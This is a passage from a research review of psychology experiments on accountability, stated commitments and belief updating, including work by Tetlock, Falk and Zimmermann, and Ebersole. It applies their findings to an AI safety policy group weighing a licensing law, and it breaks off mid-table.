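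Neither experiment tests the most obvious case of accountability after a decision, in which someone announces a view without expecting questions and later has to defend it. The jurors who learned late that they would be accountable had seen the evidence but had not yet given a verdict. The volunteers who rated first had stated a view, but they knew a conversation was coming. Someone unexpectedly asked to justify her view might bolster it more, because she chose it with less care, or might find it easier to admit that she had not thought much about it.

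The 1989 design helps rule out some other explanations for the timing effect. Accountable volunteers felt more nervous than the others (an average of 4.30 against 3.11 on a seven-point scale), whether they wrote or rated first. Nervousness alone therefore can't explain why one group's thinking became more complex and the other's simpler. Nor can self-consciousness about being tape-recorded, since all the accountable groups expected a recorder. Accountable volunteers also said they enjoyed the experiment more, so the prospect of a conversation was not simply unpleasant.

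People who rated first may have written simpler thoughts because they were preparing to defend their ratings, and not because their minds were closed. This preparation was sensible, since they were about to discuss the ratings with a partner who would have seen them. A lawyer's notes for a closing argument are one-sided even if she knows the weaknesses of her case. The experiment measured only what people chose to write in a few minutes, and some of them might have given good objections to their own position if asked. The risk for an organization is that its staff may spend months preparing to defend its position and never consider the objections.

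### Complex thinking and accurate judgment

The 1989 experiment can't show whether more complex thinking leads to better conclusions, because no rating of capital punishment is correct in the way a prediction can be. The average ratings also give little sign that self-criticism changed anyone's conclusion. Among people who wrote first, those with an unknown audience thought of more objections than those with no audience, but their average ratings were similar, at 4.68 and 4.80. Individual shifts in opposite directions could have canceled out in these averages.

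People facing an unknown audience moved only 0.12 points toward the scale's midpoint of 4, which is also evidence against the idea that they were simply choosing the middle of the scale.

Tetlock and Kim's experiment is better evidence of a benefit, because its participants made predictions that could prove wrong. Tetlock and Boettger report that the increase in complexity accounted statistically for the improvements in accuracy and confidence. But they suspected that complexity had helped because the task rewarded it. People are usually overconfident when they predict someone's answers, and noticing inconsistencies in the answers they have seen makes them more cautious about predicting the others.

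Tetlock and Boettger therefore looked for a task in which considering more information would do harm. They asked 160 undergraduates to make predictions about people from short descriptions. In one case, the students predicted the college grades of a student named Robert. Some read only that he studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. Others also read irrelevant details, such as that he was cheerful, played tennis or racquetball a few times a month, or had never dated anyone for longer than two months.

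Irrelevant details tend to pull people's predictions toward the average, which psychologists call the dilution effect. A student who studies 3 hours a week will probably get poor grades whether or not he plays tennis, but people become less sure of this once they hear about the tennis. Accountable participants showed this effect more strongly than the others. They also responded more to relevant details, such as whether the student found his courses boring, so it is unlikely that they were just giving cautious answers to avoid criticism. Accountability led them to use more of the information they had, but did not make them better at judging which information was useful.

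An analyst who expects hard questions about the licensing law may behave similarly. She should be more likely to consider the foreign regulator's missed deadlines, which would bring her estimate closer to the 44% that the evidence supports. But she might also adjust it for facts irrelevant to the deadlines, such as which city the agency will be based in, because a reviewer could ask about them. Whether accountability improves her forecast depends partly on how much irrelevant material she has to read.

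### Replications

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the 1989 experiment or of either 1983 experiment. Tetlock wrote or co-wrote all the original studies described here, so the evidence for the timing effect comes largely from one researcher and his collaborators. Large effects from groups of about 40 people also tend to shrink when others repeat an experiment with more participants. An effect of 0.9 standard deviations is therefore better read as evidence that accountability can make a noticeable difference than as a precise estimate.

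Schillemans came closest to repeating the murder trial experiment. He changed the case to one about a bankrupt semipublic organization, and asked participants to estimate how likely it was that the chief executive was guilty of mismanagement. They read 18 pieces of information, half suggesting guilt and half innocence, and then justified their estimate from memory. He ran the experiment with 86 students, 77 regulatory professionals, and 85 judges and other legal professionals.

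Accountability had no effect among the students and the regulators. Discussions afterward suggested that some participants had overlooked the sentence telling them they would be held accountable. Schillemans made accountability much more obvious for the judges and legal professionals by having them expect to explain their judgment face to face to the peers and professors at their workshop. Those who expected this remembered more of the arguments and made fewer mistakes, with differences of roughly 0.6 and 0.5 standard deviations. But they were no more likely to weigh the arguments against each other rather than just list them, which is the part of the task most similar to integrative complexity.

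The order of the evidence also had a different effect in Schillemans's experiment. Tetlock's jurors had two minutes to think before they recalled the evidence, and the first items had the most influence. Schillemans's participants went straight to their judgments, and the last items had the most influence among the students and the regulators. The article's abstract says that accountability prevented this, but the results section reports no test of that claim. Since all the accountable participants learned of their accountability before they read the case, the experiment does not test Tetlock's finding that learning of it later is too late.

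At least one related finding has failed to replicate. Schulz-Hardt and Rollwage (2023) tried to confirm an earlier result that accountability reduces loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. They found no such effect in three experiments, the last of which closely followed the original procedure with almost twice as many participants. This does not refute the 1989 result, which concerns bolstering rather than loss aversion, but it is a reason to repeat that experiment too.

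## Experiments on whether a stated opinion slows later updating

The 1989 experiment recorded what people thought about after they had stated a view, but not whether new evidence would have changed it. Several other experiments have given people new evidence and measured how much their answers changed. They used simpler questions than capital punishment, and most didn't ask people to justify their answers. Their results appear to conflict. People who wrote down an estimate made less use of the information they received next, but people who recorded a prediction before a test learned more from the result.

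### A written estimate and a bowl of peas

Falk and Zimmermann (2018), in *Information Processing and Commitment*, found that people ended up with substantially less accurate beliefs if they had to write down an initial estimate before receiving more information. Their 2011 working paper describes an early experiment of this kind. Students at the University of Bonn sat around a table with a bowl of 3,000 peas and could earn up to €10 by estimating the number accurately. In one group, 28 students wrote down an estimate, and the experimenter came round to record it. The other 26 looked at the bowl for about as long but wrote nothing.

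All the students then received an unexpected sheet of paper with the average estimate of an earlier group, 2,615, and a note that such averages are often close to the truth. Those who had already written an estimate could revise it, and the others now gave their only estimate.

The information was useful, since only 5 of the 28 first estimates were closer to the truth than 2,615. Even so, the students who had written an estimate finished an average of 464 peas further from 2,615 than the others, and 512 peas further from the true number. That extra error was 17% of the true number and cost each of them roughly €1.70. Only 28% of them finished within 300 peas of 2,615, compared with 54% of the students who had written nothing.

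There were 54 students, and their final estimates ranged from 500 to 5,800, so a few wild guesses could have influenced these averages. A rank-based test, which limits the influence of extreme guesses, gave moderate evidence, with a p-value just under .07 for the difference in distance from 2,615 and under .03 for the difference in accuracy.

Students who had to write an estimate might have tried harder and so had more reason to trust it. Falk and Zimmermann reply that extra effort should have made these students' final estimates better, but they were worse. A stronger objection is that many of the students who wrote nothing may not have settled on a number at all, and might have adopted 2,615 because they had no estimate of their own to compare it with. The experiment would then show the effect of having an estimate, stated or not. An experimenter could check this by asking a third group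 to work out a number and keep it to themselves.

Falk and Zimmermann changed their explanation between the two papers. In 2011 they thought the students wanted to look consistent to the experimenter. They doubted that cognitive dissonance could explain the result, because both groups would have formed a belief about the peas and so felt the same discomfort. By 2018 they had concluded that an internal desire to act consistently explained their findings well.

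The later explanation is more worrying for the policy group because it implies that even a private first estimate of whether the licensing agency will meet its deadlines could slow the staff's updating. The volunteers who rated policies anonymously in 1989 did not think in simpler terms afterward, but that doesn't rule out slower updating, because an analyst can list as many objections as before and still give them too little weight.

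Another of the 2011 experiments suggests that even a casual statement can affect later choices. In the middle of a questionnaire, Falk and Zimmermann asked 32 students how much they would give to charity if they received €15. The average answer was €4.27. The students then unexpectedly received €15 and gave an average of €5.38, while 32 others who had never been asked the question gave an average of €7.63. About two thirds of those who had been asked gave exactly the amount they had named. They can't have been trying to look generous, since sticking to their answers made them give less. But deciding how much money to give is closer to choosing a strategy than to updating a belief.

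People who have stated a view do respond to some evidence. *Inertial Updating with General Information* (2025) describes an experiment by Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid in which people received recommendations from an AI system. They did not update when a recommendation agreed with their earlier belief, but moved significantly toward recommendations that disagreed with it. The paper also cites several studies in which people gave too little weight to other people's advice relative to their own initial opinions. Such studies can show that people move too little, but they can't show that stating an opinion was the cause unless they include a comparison group that never states one.

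### Whether audiences reward consistency

People may stick to their estimates partly to impress others, so Falk and Zimmermann tested whether consistency does impress others. They had students estimate how often the letter "e" appeared in two texts, and everyone knew that the number was the same in both. In one version of the experiment, 32 other students each chose one of two estimators for a third task, and earned more if the person they chose did well. When choosing, they saw only how far apart each estimator's two answers were.

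Three quarters of the people choosing between estimators picked the one whose two answers were closer together. The estimators had anticipated this, and their two answers differed by an average of 17, compared with 54 in a version where nobody was choosing between them. *Consistency as a Signal of Skills* (Falk and Zimmermann, 2017), the published paper on this question, likewise reports that people value consistency in others and that this leads them to act consistently.

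Students with more consistent answers were also more accurate when nobody was choosing, so consistency was a reasonable sign of skill. This relationship almost disappeared when someone was choosing, because poor estimators then also gave two similar answers. The consistency-signaling model predicts this pattern.

However, the students received no new evidence between the two texts, so any difference between their answers was a mistake. The experiment does not show that an audience would think less of an analyst who moved from 70% to 44% after reading about the foreign regulator. To test that, the experimenters would have to show the audience the new evidence as well as the change.

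### What people read and whom they ask

Commitment can also slow updating by affecting which evidence people look at. It was already well established that people who have made a decision prefer information that supports it. In the earlier experiments, people chose what to read from an overview of everything available. In *Confirmation bias in sequential information search after preliminary decisions*, Jonas, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2001) found an even stronger preference when people came across information one piece at a time. In two of their four experiments, they traced the increase to commitment, which grew because people kept returning their attention to their decision.

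This resembles how a policy group's staff would work. If they drafted an endorsement in the first week and then came across reports on licensing one by one over three months, each report would remind them of the draft. They might do better to draw up the whole reading list before drafting anything. But Jonas and colleagues studied what people wanted to read, and someone who reads mostly supportive reports can still weigh each one correctly.

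Recording a provisional answer can also make professionals less willing to consult others. *Who Goes First?* (2022) describes a radiology experiment in which some participants recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing an AI system's output, while others saw it from the start. Those who recorded a diagnosis first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion.

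Making a provisional diagnosis could improve decisions when the AI is often mistaken, because it helps people resist wrong advice. A first estimate might similarly help a policy group that receives a lot of misleading material from lobbyists, but the group would probably resist accurate reports too. The reluctance to ask a colleague is harder to defend, because asking is one way to tell accurate reports from misleading ones.

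### Opinions stated in surveys

Much larger experiments suggest that simply answering a question commits people very little. Political scientists testing whether an argument or a piece of news changes people's opinions used to avoid asking for the opinion beforehand, partly because they feared people would stick to their first answers. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, tested this by comparing surveys that asked for an opinion twice with surveys that asked only at the end. Their preprint, *Increasing Precision in Survey Experiments Without Introducing Bias*, reports that across six studies the first question introduced "little to no bias."

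Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025) found that asking for people's opinions first slightly weakened the effects of the material they then saw. Their paper, *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, covers six classic experiments with 13,163 American adults in total, about 240 times as many people as in the pea-estimation experiment. If stating an opinion usually halved people's response to evidence, studies of this size should have detected it easily.

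The difference may come from how strongly each statement committed people. The students in Bonn watched an experimenter write down their numbers, whereas a survey respondent usually ticks a box and never meets the researcher. If so, the fear of looking inconsistent matters more than Falk and Zimmermann's 2018 conclusion suggests. But the questions also differed, since a student who changes an estimate from 1,200 peas to 2,600 plainly admits a mistake, while a respondent can move slightly on an opinion scale without admitting one.

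To test directly whether stating an opinion publicly slows later updating, researchers could have some people make a statement publicly and others make the same statement privately, then give everyone the same evidence. No experiment published between 2020 and 2026 appears to have done this. The researchers would also need to measure private beliefs at the end, because public statements may differ from them, as *The effects of social feedback on private opinions* points out.

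### Predictions recorded before a test

In *Pre-commitment and Updating Beliefs*, a psychology dissertation at the University of Virginia, Ebersole (2019) found that commitment could increase updating. In the first two of seven studies, participants worked on a challenging set of anagrams. Some predicted their performance before starting, and others reported their predictions only after finishing. Those who predicted in advance made less accurate predictions and changed their beliefs about their own verbal ability more.

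The likely reason is hindsight bias, the tendency to think, after learning a result, that one expected it all along. Suppose someone expects to solve twelve anagrams and solves six. If she wrote down her prediction, she has to explain a gap of six. If nobody asks until afterward, she may sincerely report that she expected eight, which leaves a gap of only two. Ebersole's later studies support this account. The extra updating came from the larger gap between prediction and result, not from faulty memories of how people had first rated their ability.

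How much people updated was related to how valid they thought the anagram task was, so someone who disliked her score could presumably still avoid the conclusion by deciding that anagrams have little to do with verbal ability. Similarly, if the licensing agency missed its deadlines, a group that had publicly predicted success could decide that Congress had given the agency too little money for a fair test.

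More updating isn't necessarily better. The anagrams were hard, so a low score partly reflected their difficulty. A participant who concluded from it that she had poor verbal skills may have overreacted, and one who shifted her prediction afterward may have ended with the more accurate belief. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to know how much a given score should change a person's opinion of her ability.

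Evidence from working scientists casts some doubt on the mechanism. Many scientists now preregister their studies, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses before they see the results. One argument for doing so is that it protects against hindsight bias. If it does, scientists who preregister should find their results more surprising. Blank, Kieslich and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does preregistration protect against hindsight bias?* with people who had presented posters at scientific conferences. Among 351 presenters, the correlation between preregistration and surprise was −0.01, according to Rubin in *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias*.

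Attempts to replicate hindsight bias have had mixed results. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications, lists three attempts to repeat the classic 1975 research. Two failed, and the one that succeeded had 890 participants. All of this makes it risky to assume that the effect on anagram solvers extends to professionals who make predictions about their own field. It doesn't directly contradict Ebersole, because the presenters had chosen for themselves whether to preregister, and they reported how expected their results seemed, not whether they had changed their minds.

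### Before and after the answer arrives

One possible explanation for the conflict is that people defend an opinion on an open question because nothing will conclusively prove it wrong, whereas they can't easily deny an error in a specific prediction that someone will soon check. The pea experiment doesn't fit this explanation, because the students held on to their estimates even though they had given a specific number, the question had a right answer, and they lost money for being wrong.

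The two experiments differed more clearly in what people learned afterward. The students in Bonn saw only another group's average, which they could dismiss as no better than their own guess, while the anagram solvers learned how they had actually done. A statement may therefore slow people's response to partial evidence but also make them learn more once they know the answer.

A single published forecast could have both effects on the policy group. Suppose the group publishes its 70% estimate that the licensing agency will meet its deadlines. When the report on the foreign regulator appears two months later, the staff are like the students with the peas, and may lower their estimate only to 60% when they should lower it to 44%. When the licensing agency has been running for a year and has missed most of its deadlines, they are like the anagram solvers. Because they published the 70% estimate,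 they will not believe that they had expected trouble all along, and they may become more skeptical about regulators in general.

The experiments support separate parts of this account. Falk and Zimmermann found less response to a clue, and Ebersole found more updating after a result. Neither project varied only the kind of evidence, so it is conjecture that the kind of evidence explains the difference. The comparison groups also differed, since Falk and Zimmermann compared people who had stated an estimate with people who had not, while all of Ebersole's participants in the first studies reported a prediction at some point. The peas experiment measured changes in the estimate itself, whereas the anagram experiments measured changes in a broader belief that the prediction helped to test.

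The original contrast between opinions and predictions remains plausible, but it too lacks a direct test. *How Convincing Is a Crowd?* hints that the kind of claim matters. People rated how strongly they believed various claims, saw what others thought, and usually moved toward the consensus. How far they moved depended on how knowable the claim was. But the study tested how persuasive a consensus is and did not examine commitment. A direct test would randomly assign people to state an opinion, a checkable prediction or nothing, and then show everyone a clue followed by the answer.

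Ebersole's last study suggests that people can reduce bias by committing to an evaluation of new evidence before they know the results. When participants did this with new scientific studies, it eliminated the link between their initial beliefs and their evaluations of the evidence, and they updated their beliefs more.

The policy group could do the same with the report on the foreign regulator. Before opening it, the staff would write down that it had a 20% chance of describing missed deadlines if their forecast was right, and a 60% chance if their forecast was wrong. If the report did describe missed deadlines, they could not easily claim that they would have expected this either way. Because they would have committed only to how strong the evidence would be, they would have no conclusion to defend.

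### Bias before any decision

In experiments that compare people who have committed themselves with people who haven't, the second group often already leans toward one side. *People use less information than they think to make up their minds* (2019), based on seven studies, argues that people expect to weigh evidence patiently but start to take a stance from the first piece. Once they lean toward one side, they interpret later evidence as more favorable to it than it is, which psychologists call predecisional distortion.

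Newswise's *Jurors Distort Evidence to Favor Their Tentative Verdict* (2001) describes two experiments by Kurt Carlson and J. Edward Russo. They showed 248 students a video made for real jurors that warned against hasty conclusions, then gave them the materials of a mock civil or criminal case. The students noted which side each piece of evidence favored, which verdict they were leaning toward, and how confident they were that it would win. Carlson and Russo then repeated the procedure with 148 prospective jurors at a courthouse in Wisconsin.

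Seventy-five percent of the students distorted the evidence at least somewhat in favor of the verdict that was leading at the time. Eighty-five percent of the prospective jurors did too, and their average distortion was about twice as large. These percentages are less striking than they seem, because random variation alone might have made about half of a group of unbiased jurors appear to favor the leading verdict. Asking people to name a leading verdict after each piece of evidence may also have strengthened their leanings. But distortion increased with confidence in the leading verdict, as one would expect if the leaning caused it.

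Even balanced evidence can then make people more confident. Suppose the policy group is 70% confident that the agency will meet its deadlines, and it reads two reports. The first is three times as likely to appear if the agency will meet them as if it won't, and the second is three times as likely to appear if it won't. After reading both, the group should still be at 70%. If it treats the second report as only one and a half times as likely, it will end up at 82%.

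Bond, Carlson and colleagues (2007), in *Information distortion in the evaluation of a single option*, found the same bias in three experiments where people evaluated only one thing, a task closer to deciding whether to endorse a bill. They attribute the bias to a preference for coherence, which leads people to interpret new information to fit what they already think. It can occur without a commitment or an audience. They also cite an experiment in which the order of the information determined which of two brands took an early lead, and about 70% of people went on to choose that brand. So if everything the group read in its first week happened to come from supporters of licensing, three months of silence would not necessarily undo the effect.

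*Predecisional Distortion of Information by Auditors and Salespersons* found that accountability helped only a little, even though the participants had not yet made a decision. According to INFORMS's *Accountability Keeps Decisions More Honest –Sometimes– Says Study of Two Professions* (2000), 90 auditors from KPMG and 76 salespeople from a drug company made three choices, such as which of two restaurants to use for a business dinner. The kind of accountability a supervisor's review creates reduced distortion somewhat among the salespeople and not at all among the auditors.

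The auditors distorted the information significantly less than the salespeople to begin with, and the researchers suggest that the auditors behaved as if they were always accountable. Staff at a research organization with demanding reviewers might likewise gain little from one more review. The researchers also think that people don't notice themselves distorting information. If so, an analyst who expects hard questions may prepare answers to every objection she can think of without realizing that she has misjudged the strength of the reports her answers rely on.

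Carlson and Russo advise people to delay any overall judgment as long as possible. They also cite unpublished evidence that people can greatly reduce the bias once they know about it, although the warning in the jurors' video did not prevent the bias.

A supervisor's opinion, like early evidence, can create a leaning. Wilks (2002), in *Predecisional distortion of evidence as a consequence of real-time audit review*, asked auditors to judge whether a company could stay in business. Some learned the opinion of the partner in charge before they evaluated the evidence, and others learned it afterward. Those who learned it before rated individual pieces of evidence as more consistent with the partner's view and made final judgments closer to it.

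Both groups knew the partner's view before they gave their final judgments, so the wish to please him can't by itself explain why their judgments differed. In a second experiment, Wilks found that auditors expected subordinates to agree with their supervisors, but did not expect them to agree more if they heard the supervisor's view earlier. So a director who tells her staff in the first week that she favors licensing may expect them to flatter her in the final memo, but not realize that she has also changed how they read the evidence.

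## What reviews of the experiments say about when accountability helps

By the late 1990s, psychologists had found that accountability improved people's judgment in some experiments, made no difference in others, and sometimes made it worse. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the research to work out when each happens. They concluded that people think most carefully and self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will be accountable to an audience whose views they don't know. People also need to believe that the audience is well informed, wants an accurate answer, cares more about how they reason than about which answer they give, and has a legitimate reason to ask.

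### Why each condition should matter

The social contingency model explains why it matters when people learn they will be held accountable and whether they know their audience's views. Someone who has no position to defend and no opinion to copy has to work out what she thinks.

An informed audience should help because people prepare for the objections they expect to hear. If the policy group's reviewers know nothing about AI, the staff can skip the question of how a licensing agency would measure a model's capability. But expertise can't be essential, because the effect was large in the 1989 experiment even though the audience was just another participant. Almost anyone can think of an objection to capital punishment, so expertise may matter more on technical subjects.

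If the audience wants accuracy, people have a reason to look for the right answer instead of one that pleases the audience. If the audience also cares about how they decide, they can prepare for its questions even when they can't control whether they turn out to be right. Patil and colleagues describe a theory that outcome accountability creates so much stress that people think rigidly, while process accountability reassures them they'll be safe if they can defend their methods.

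The legitimacy of a demand for accountability should matter because people who find the demand intrusive or insulting may resist it instead of reconsidering their views. Patil and colleagues cite many studies in which people reacted badly to controls that implied they were lazy or incompetent. Those studies cover workplace controls in general, so they are only indirect evidence about how well people reason.

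An experiment that varied all six conditions independently would need 64 groups, or more than 2,500 people at 40 per group. Lerner and Tetlock's list is therefore best read as combining findings from separate experiments. It does not show that all six conditions are necessary, or how much each one adds to the others.

### A count of 266 experiments

Aleksovska, Schillemans and Grimmelikhuijsen (2019) wrote a broader review for public administration researchers, *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability*. They screened 6,559 publications and included 211, which described 266 experiments. They found that accountability had many desirable effects on individuals' decisions and behavior. In a conference version, *Lessons for Public Administration from Five Decades of Experimental and Behavioral Research*, they suggested that public administration researchers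 might have been too critical of accountability.

This sounds more encouraging than Tetlock's remark to Beck, in Government Executive (2017), that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment. Both could be right. In many experiments, participants learn at the start that they will have to explain themselves to a researcher, a stranger with no obvious preference about their answers. These favorable conditions are rare at work, so an average over experiments may overstate how well accountability works in organizations.

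The averages also don't measure how large the effects were. Aleksovska and colleagues averaged scores of 1 for a positive effect, −1 for a negative effect and 0 for no effect, so an effect that appeared in two experiments out of three would score 0.67 whether it was large or tiny. A desirable effect doesn't always mean a better decision, either. The most common finding was that accountable people took longer to decide, and researchers had tested the quality of the decision only 26 times.

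Few of the experiments appear to concern timing. The review has a separate diagram for timing, but its key shows only the direction of each effect, not the number of experiments. The list of studies includes at least four in which Tetlock varied the timing: the murder trial, the personality predictions, the 1989 experiment and one from 1985. In the 1985 experiment, people read an essay and judged what its writer really believed. Readers tend to assume that writers believe what they argue, even when the position was assigned. People made this mistake less if they knew before reading that they would have to justify their judgment, but learning it afterward did not help.

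The four experiments make up 1.5% of the total. Even if the true number were five times as high, fewer than one in ten would be relevant to when an organization should commit itself.

Researchers outside Tetlock's group have done more work on accountability to audiences whose views are known. Several teams have run experiments on how auditors respond to the opinions of partners and reviewers. In a 2002 experiment, Quinn and Schlenker found that accountable people were more willing to depart from an audience's known preference if the researchers had first prompted them to aim for accuracy.

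### When careful thinking makes judgment worse

Lerner and Tetlock's conditions predict how hard people will think, but not whether they will be right. They argued in their 1999 review, and again in *Bridging Individual, Interpersonal, and Institutional Approaches to Judgment and Decision Making* (2003), that accountability's effect on accuracy depends on why people were making mistakes.

Accountability helps when people are overlooking information in front of them, because it makes them more attentive. It makes little difference when they lack a technique. An analyst who has never heard of Bayes' rule is unlikely to work out that her confidence should fall from 70% to 44%, even if she knows reviewers will question her. Accountability can make judgment worse when people already give weight to irrelevant information or choose whatever is easiest to justify.

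Patil and colleagues cite an experiment in which process accountability made people more susceptible to the decoy effect, which illustrates the last problem. A decoy is clearly worse than one of the other options and makes that option look better by comparison. Suppose the policy group is choosing between the licensing law and a law that would make AI companies liable for harm. If someone introduces a second, badly drafted licensing bill, the staff can easily defend the original as the better of the two licensing bills, although they have learned nothing about whether licensing is better than liability.

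Tetlock and Boettger's 1989 experiment on irrelevant details is more worrying because it met the most important of Lerner and Tetlock's conditions. Before they saw any evidence, the accountable students knew that researchers would interview them about how they used information, and they had no reason to think that the researchers favored a particular answer. They also knew that if they found the information useless, they could ignore it and predict an average grade of 3.0.

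When the students knew only how many hours Robert studied, their predictions were about 0.6 grade points from the average, whether or not they were accountable. Adding irrelevant details reduced this distance to 0.32 points among students who were not accountable and to 0.11 among those who were. The details thus reduced the accountable students' response to his study hours by about four fifths, compared with a little under half for the others.

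The students also estimated how likely a therapy patient was to be a child abuser, and the results were similar. Because the same students judged both cases, the second result does not independently confirm the first. Each group also had only about 20 students.

The accountable students' written responses show how they went wrong. One interpreted Robert's short relationships as a sign of emotional instability, which would hurt his grades. Another thought his cheerfulness meant he was superficial. A third reasoned that he must have a lot of energy because he played sports, and that this would help him. Tetlock and Boettger found that when students had irrelevant details, those with more complex impressions of Robert made predictions closer to the average (a correlation of −0.46). When all the details were relevant, the more complex thinkers tended to make more extreme predictions, although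 that correlation could have been due to chance. Integrative complexity is therefore a poor proxy for accuracy.

One objection is that the students were behaving reasonably. In ordinary conversation, people mention facts they think are relevant, so a student might assume that the researchers had a reason for mentioning tennis. Tetlock, Lerner and Boettger tested this idea in 1996 and found that accountable people did not give weight to the irrelevant details when they knew that nobody had checked the information for relevance. The policy group's director could make clear that nobody has checked a pile of reports on licensing for relevance. But a lobbyist will usually present everything in a briefing as relevant.

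Accountability can also lead people to emphasize what their own side values, as it sometimes did for the advertising staff in Brown's 1999 experiment, *Do the Right Thing*. A policy group might have the same problem if its technical staff want the respect of AI researchers and its lobbyists want that of congressional aides. Both could prepare carefully for the meeting about licensing and still raise only the points their own peers admire.

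### Process and outcome accountability

Most early experiments favored process accountability. Patil and colleagues cite studies in which it made people less likely to put more money into a failing project and improved how well their stated probabilities matched what happened.

*The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance* (Sharon, Drach-Zahavy and Srulovici, 2022) combined nine experiments that directly compared outcome and process accountability. The table shows the differences between them, measured in standard deviations. A negative number means outcome accountability worked better.

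| Tasks | Experiments | Average difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 9 | −0.09 | −0.21 to 0.03 |
| More complex | 6 | −0.48 | −0.62 to −0.33 |
| Simpler | 3 | 0.96 | 0.72 to 1.20 |

Sharon and colleagues attribute the pattern to the mental effort that process accountability requires. People doing a simple task have enough capacity left to examine their reasoning, and they benefit from doing so, but a complex task may already give them as much to think about as they can manage.

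The division between simple and complex tasks is not very secure. Two doctoral candidates in nursing rated each task from 0 to 3 in three respects. No task scored more than 3 out of a possible 9, so the "complex" tasks were complex only compared with the others. Inventing ideas for new products scored 0. The results also varied widely within each category, and chance could explain only about 8% of the variation among the complex tasks and 16% among the simple ones.

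The ten-month forecasting tournament that Chang and colleagues studied supplied more than half of the weight in the result for complex tasks, judging by the group sizes and the width of the confidence interval. Sharon and colleagues also had to leave out the experiment in which process accountability had improved probability estimates, because its published results lacked the necessary figures. Their analysis is good evidence that neither kind of accountability is always better, but weak evidence about when each kind is better.

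The earlier experiments may have favored process accountability partly because they were short. People who must justify their method know immediately what to pay attention to, while people judged only on accuracy need to see some results and adjust their approach, which a single session rarely allows.

Patil and colleagues point out two other differences that may have biased the comparison. First, standards were usually unclear under process accountability, whereas people under outcome accountability often knew how researchers would judge them. Second, people under process accountability usually expected an interview about how they had reached their decisions, which may have made them feel that the researchers valued their thinking. Some participants under outcome accountability met no interviewer and just received a bonus for good results, so the experiments may have partly compared a respectful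 audience with an impersonal one.

If unclear standards explain part of the benefit, clear rules might reduce it. *Accountable for What?* compared civil servants who had to answer for following specific rules with others who had to meet looser standards or none. The results did not clearly support the study's predictions. A policy group that requires every memo to cite three critics can't assume that the rule will make its staff more self-critical, but there is also no good evidence that it would do harm.

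### How an AI safety organization's audiences compare

AI safety organizations answer mainly to funders, allies, critics, officials and the press. The table rates how well each audience would meet Lerner and Tetlock's conditions in the licensing case, and adds a panel of outside reviewers for comparison. The ratings are judgments about typical cases, since nobody has measured how well these audiences meet the conditions.

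| Audience | Are its views unknown? | Is it informed? | Does it want accuracy? | Does it ask about reasoning? | Do staff accept its right to ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main funder | No | Partly | Partly | Sometimes | Yes |
| Allied groups | No | Yes | Partly | Seldom | Yes |
| Critics in industry | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Often not |
| Congressional staff | Sometimes | Varies | Usually | Sometimes | Yes |
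| Journalists | Sometimes | Varies | Partly | Sometimes | Usually |
| Outside reviewers with no public position | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The table omits timing because it depends on when an audience asks its questions. Critics and journalists usually respond to something the group has already published, by which time the staff have a position to defend. A funder or a congressional aide can more easily ask for the group's view before the group has formed one.

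The group most needs the approval of its funder and allies, and the staff know that both favor licensing, so the social contingency model predicts that the staff will conform. Even if these audiences were expert, polite and sincerely interested in the truth, the staff would still know which conclusion would please them. Money and friendship add to the pressure. City Ethics' *Summer Reading* quotes the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who doubts that people will reason open-mindedly when self-interest, social identity and strong emotions push them toward a conclusion. He notes that Tetlock's experiments left these pressures out.

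Critics in industry know the subject and will look for mistakes, so expecting their questions should make the staff consider more objections. In the 1989 experiment, though, people with a conservative partner thought in less complex ways than people whose partner's views were unknown. The staff may also think an AI company's lobbyist has no right to demand explanations. They could then prepare answers to the company's arguments without asking whether any of those arguments are correct.

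Among the group's usual audiences, officials come closest to meeting the right conditions. An undecided Senate aide advising on the bill needs to know whether the agency would meet its deadlines, and she may not have revealed a preference. But the staff can often guess her employer's view, and she may have only ten minutes to hear their reasoning. A journalist's opinion may be as hard to predict, but a journalist who wants a clear quotation gives the staff a reason to sound certain.

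The pressure to agree with an audience whose opinion is known varies. Tetlock and Mellers point out that audiences also differ in how well they tolerate dissent and how strongly they react to success or failure. Staff have less reason to conform to a funder with a record of renewing grants to groups that opposed its views than to one that has dropped such groups.

Aleksovska and Schillemans (2022) argue in *Dissecting multiple accountabilities* that answering to several audiences at once is difficult mainly because their demands conflict, not because there are several of them. Green, Visser and Tetlock (2000) studied people under pressure from conflicting audiences, and distinguished an effortful search for complex compromises from low-effort ways of evading the problem. If the funder wants an endorsement and an influential senator opposes licensing, the staff might work out which version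 of the law would answer the senator's objections, or they might publish a statement vague enough to offend neither.

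## Forecasters, experts and committees outside the laboratory

Researchers have followed forecasters, political experts and central bankers who stated a view, learned more over months or years, and then had to decide whether to change it. Some revised their views readily and others barely changed them. The people who soon found out whether they had been right seem to have revised their views most easily, but few of these studies can separate the effect of stating a view from other influences.

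### Ten months of accountable forecasting

The best evidence comes from the forecasting tournament that dominates Sharon and colleagues' result for complex tasks. Chang and colleagues ran it from August 2014 to June 2015 as part of a competition sponsored by IARPA, which funds research for the U.S. intelligence agencies. The 1,850 participants could forecast up to 137 world events, such as whether Russia would annex more Ukrainian territory by the end of 2014. They gave probabilities, which they could explain in writing and revise until the question closed.

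All participants first took a 90-minute online course in forecasting methods. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three kinds of accountability. About a third worked alone, and the rest worked in teams of about 13.

Under outcome accountability, only accuracy counted. Under process accountability, forecasters received a monthly score for how they worked. Half of the score measured habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as making more forecasts per question and linking to more sources. The forecasters didn't know exactly which habits counted. The other half came from forecasters outside the experiment, who rated the written justifications without seeing the writer's name or probability. Under hybrid accountability, accuracy and process counted equally.

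To compare the groups, the researchers averaged each group's forecasts every day and calculated the Brier score of the average. The last column of the table converts each score into the probability a forecaster would have to assign to the correct answer, on each of a series of yes-or-no questions, to get the same score.

| Group | Brier score | Equivalent probability on the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
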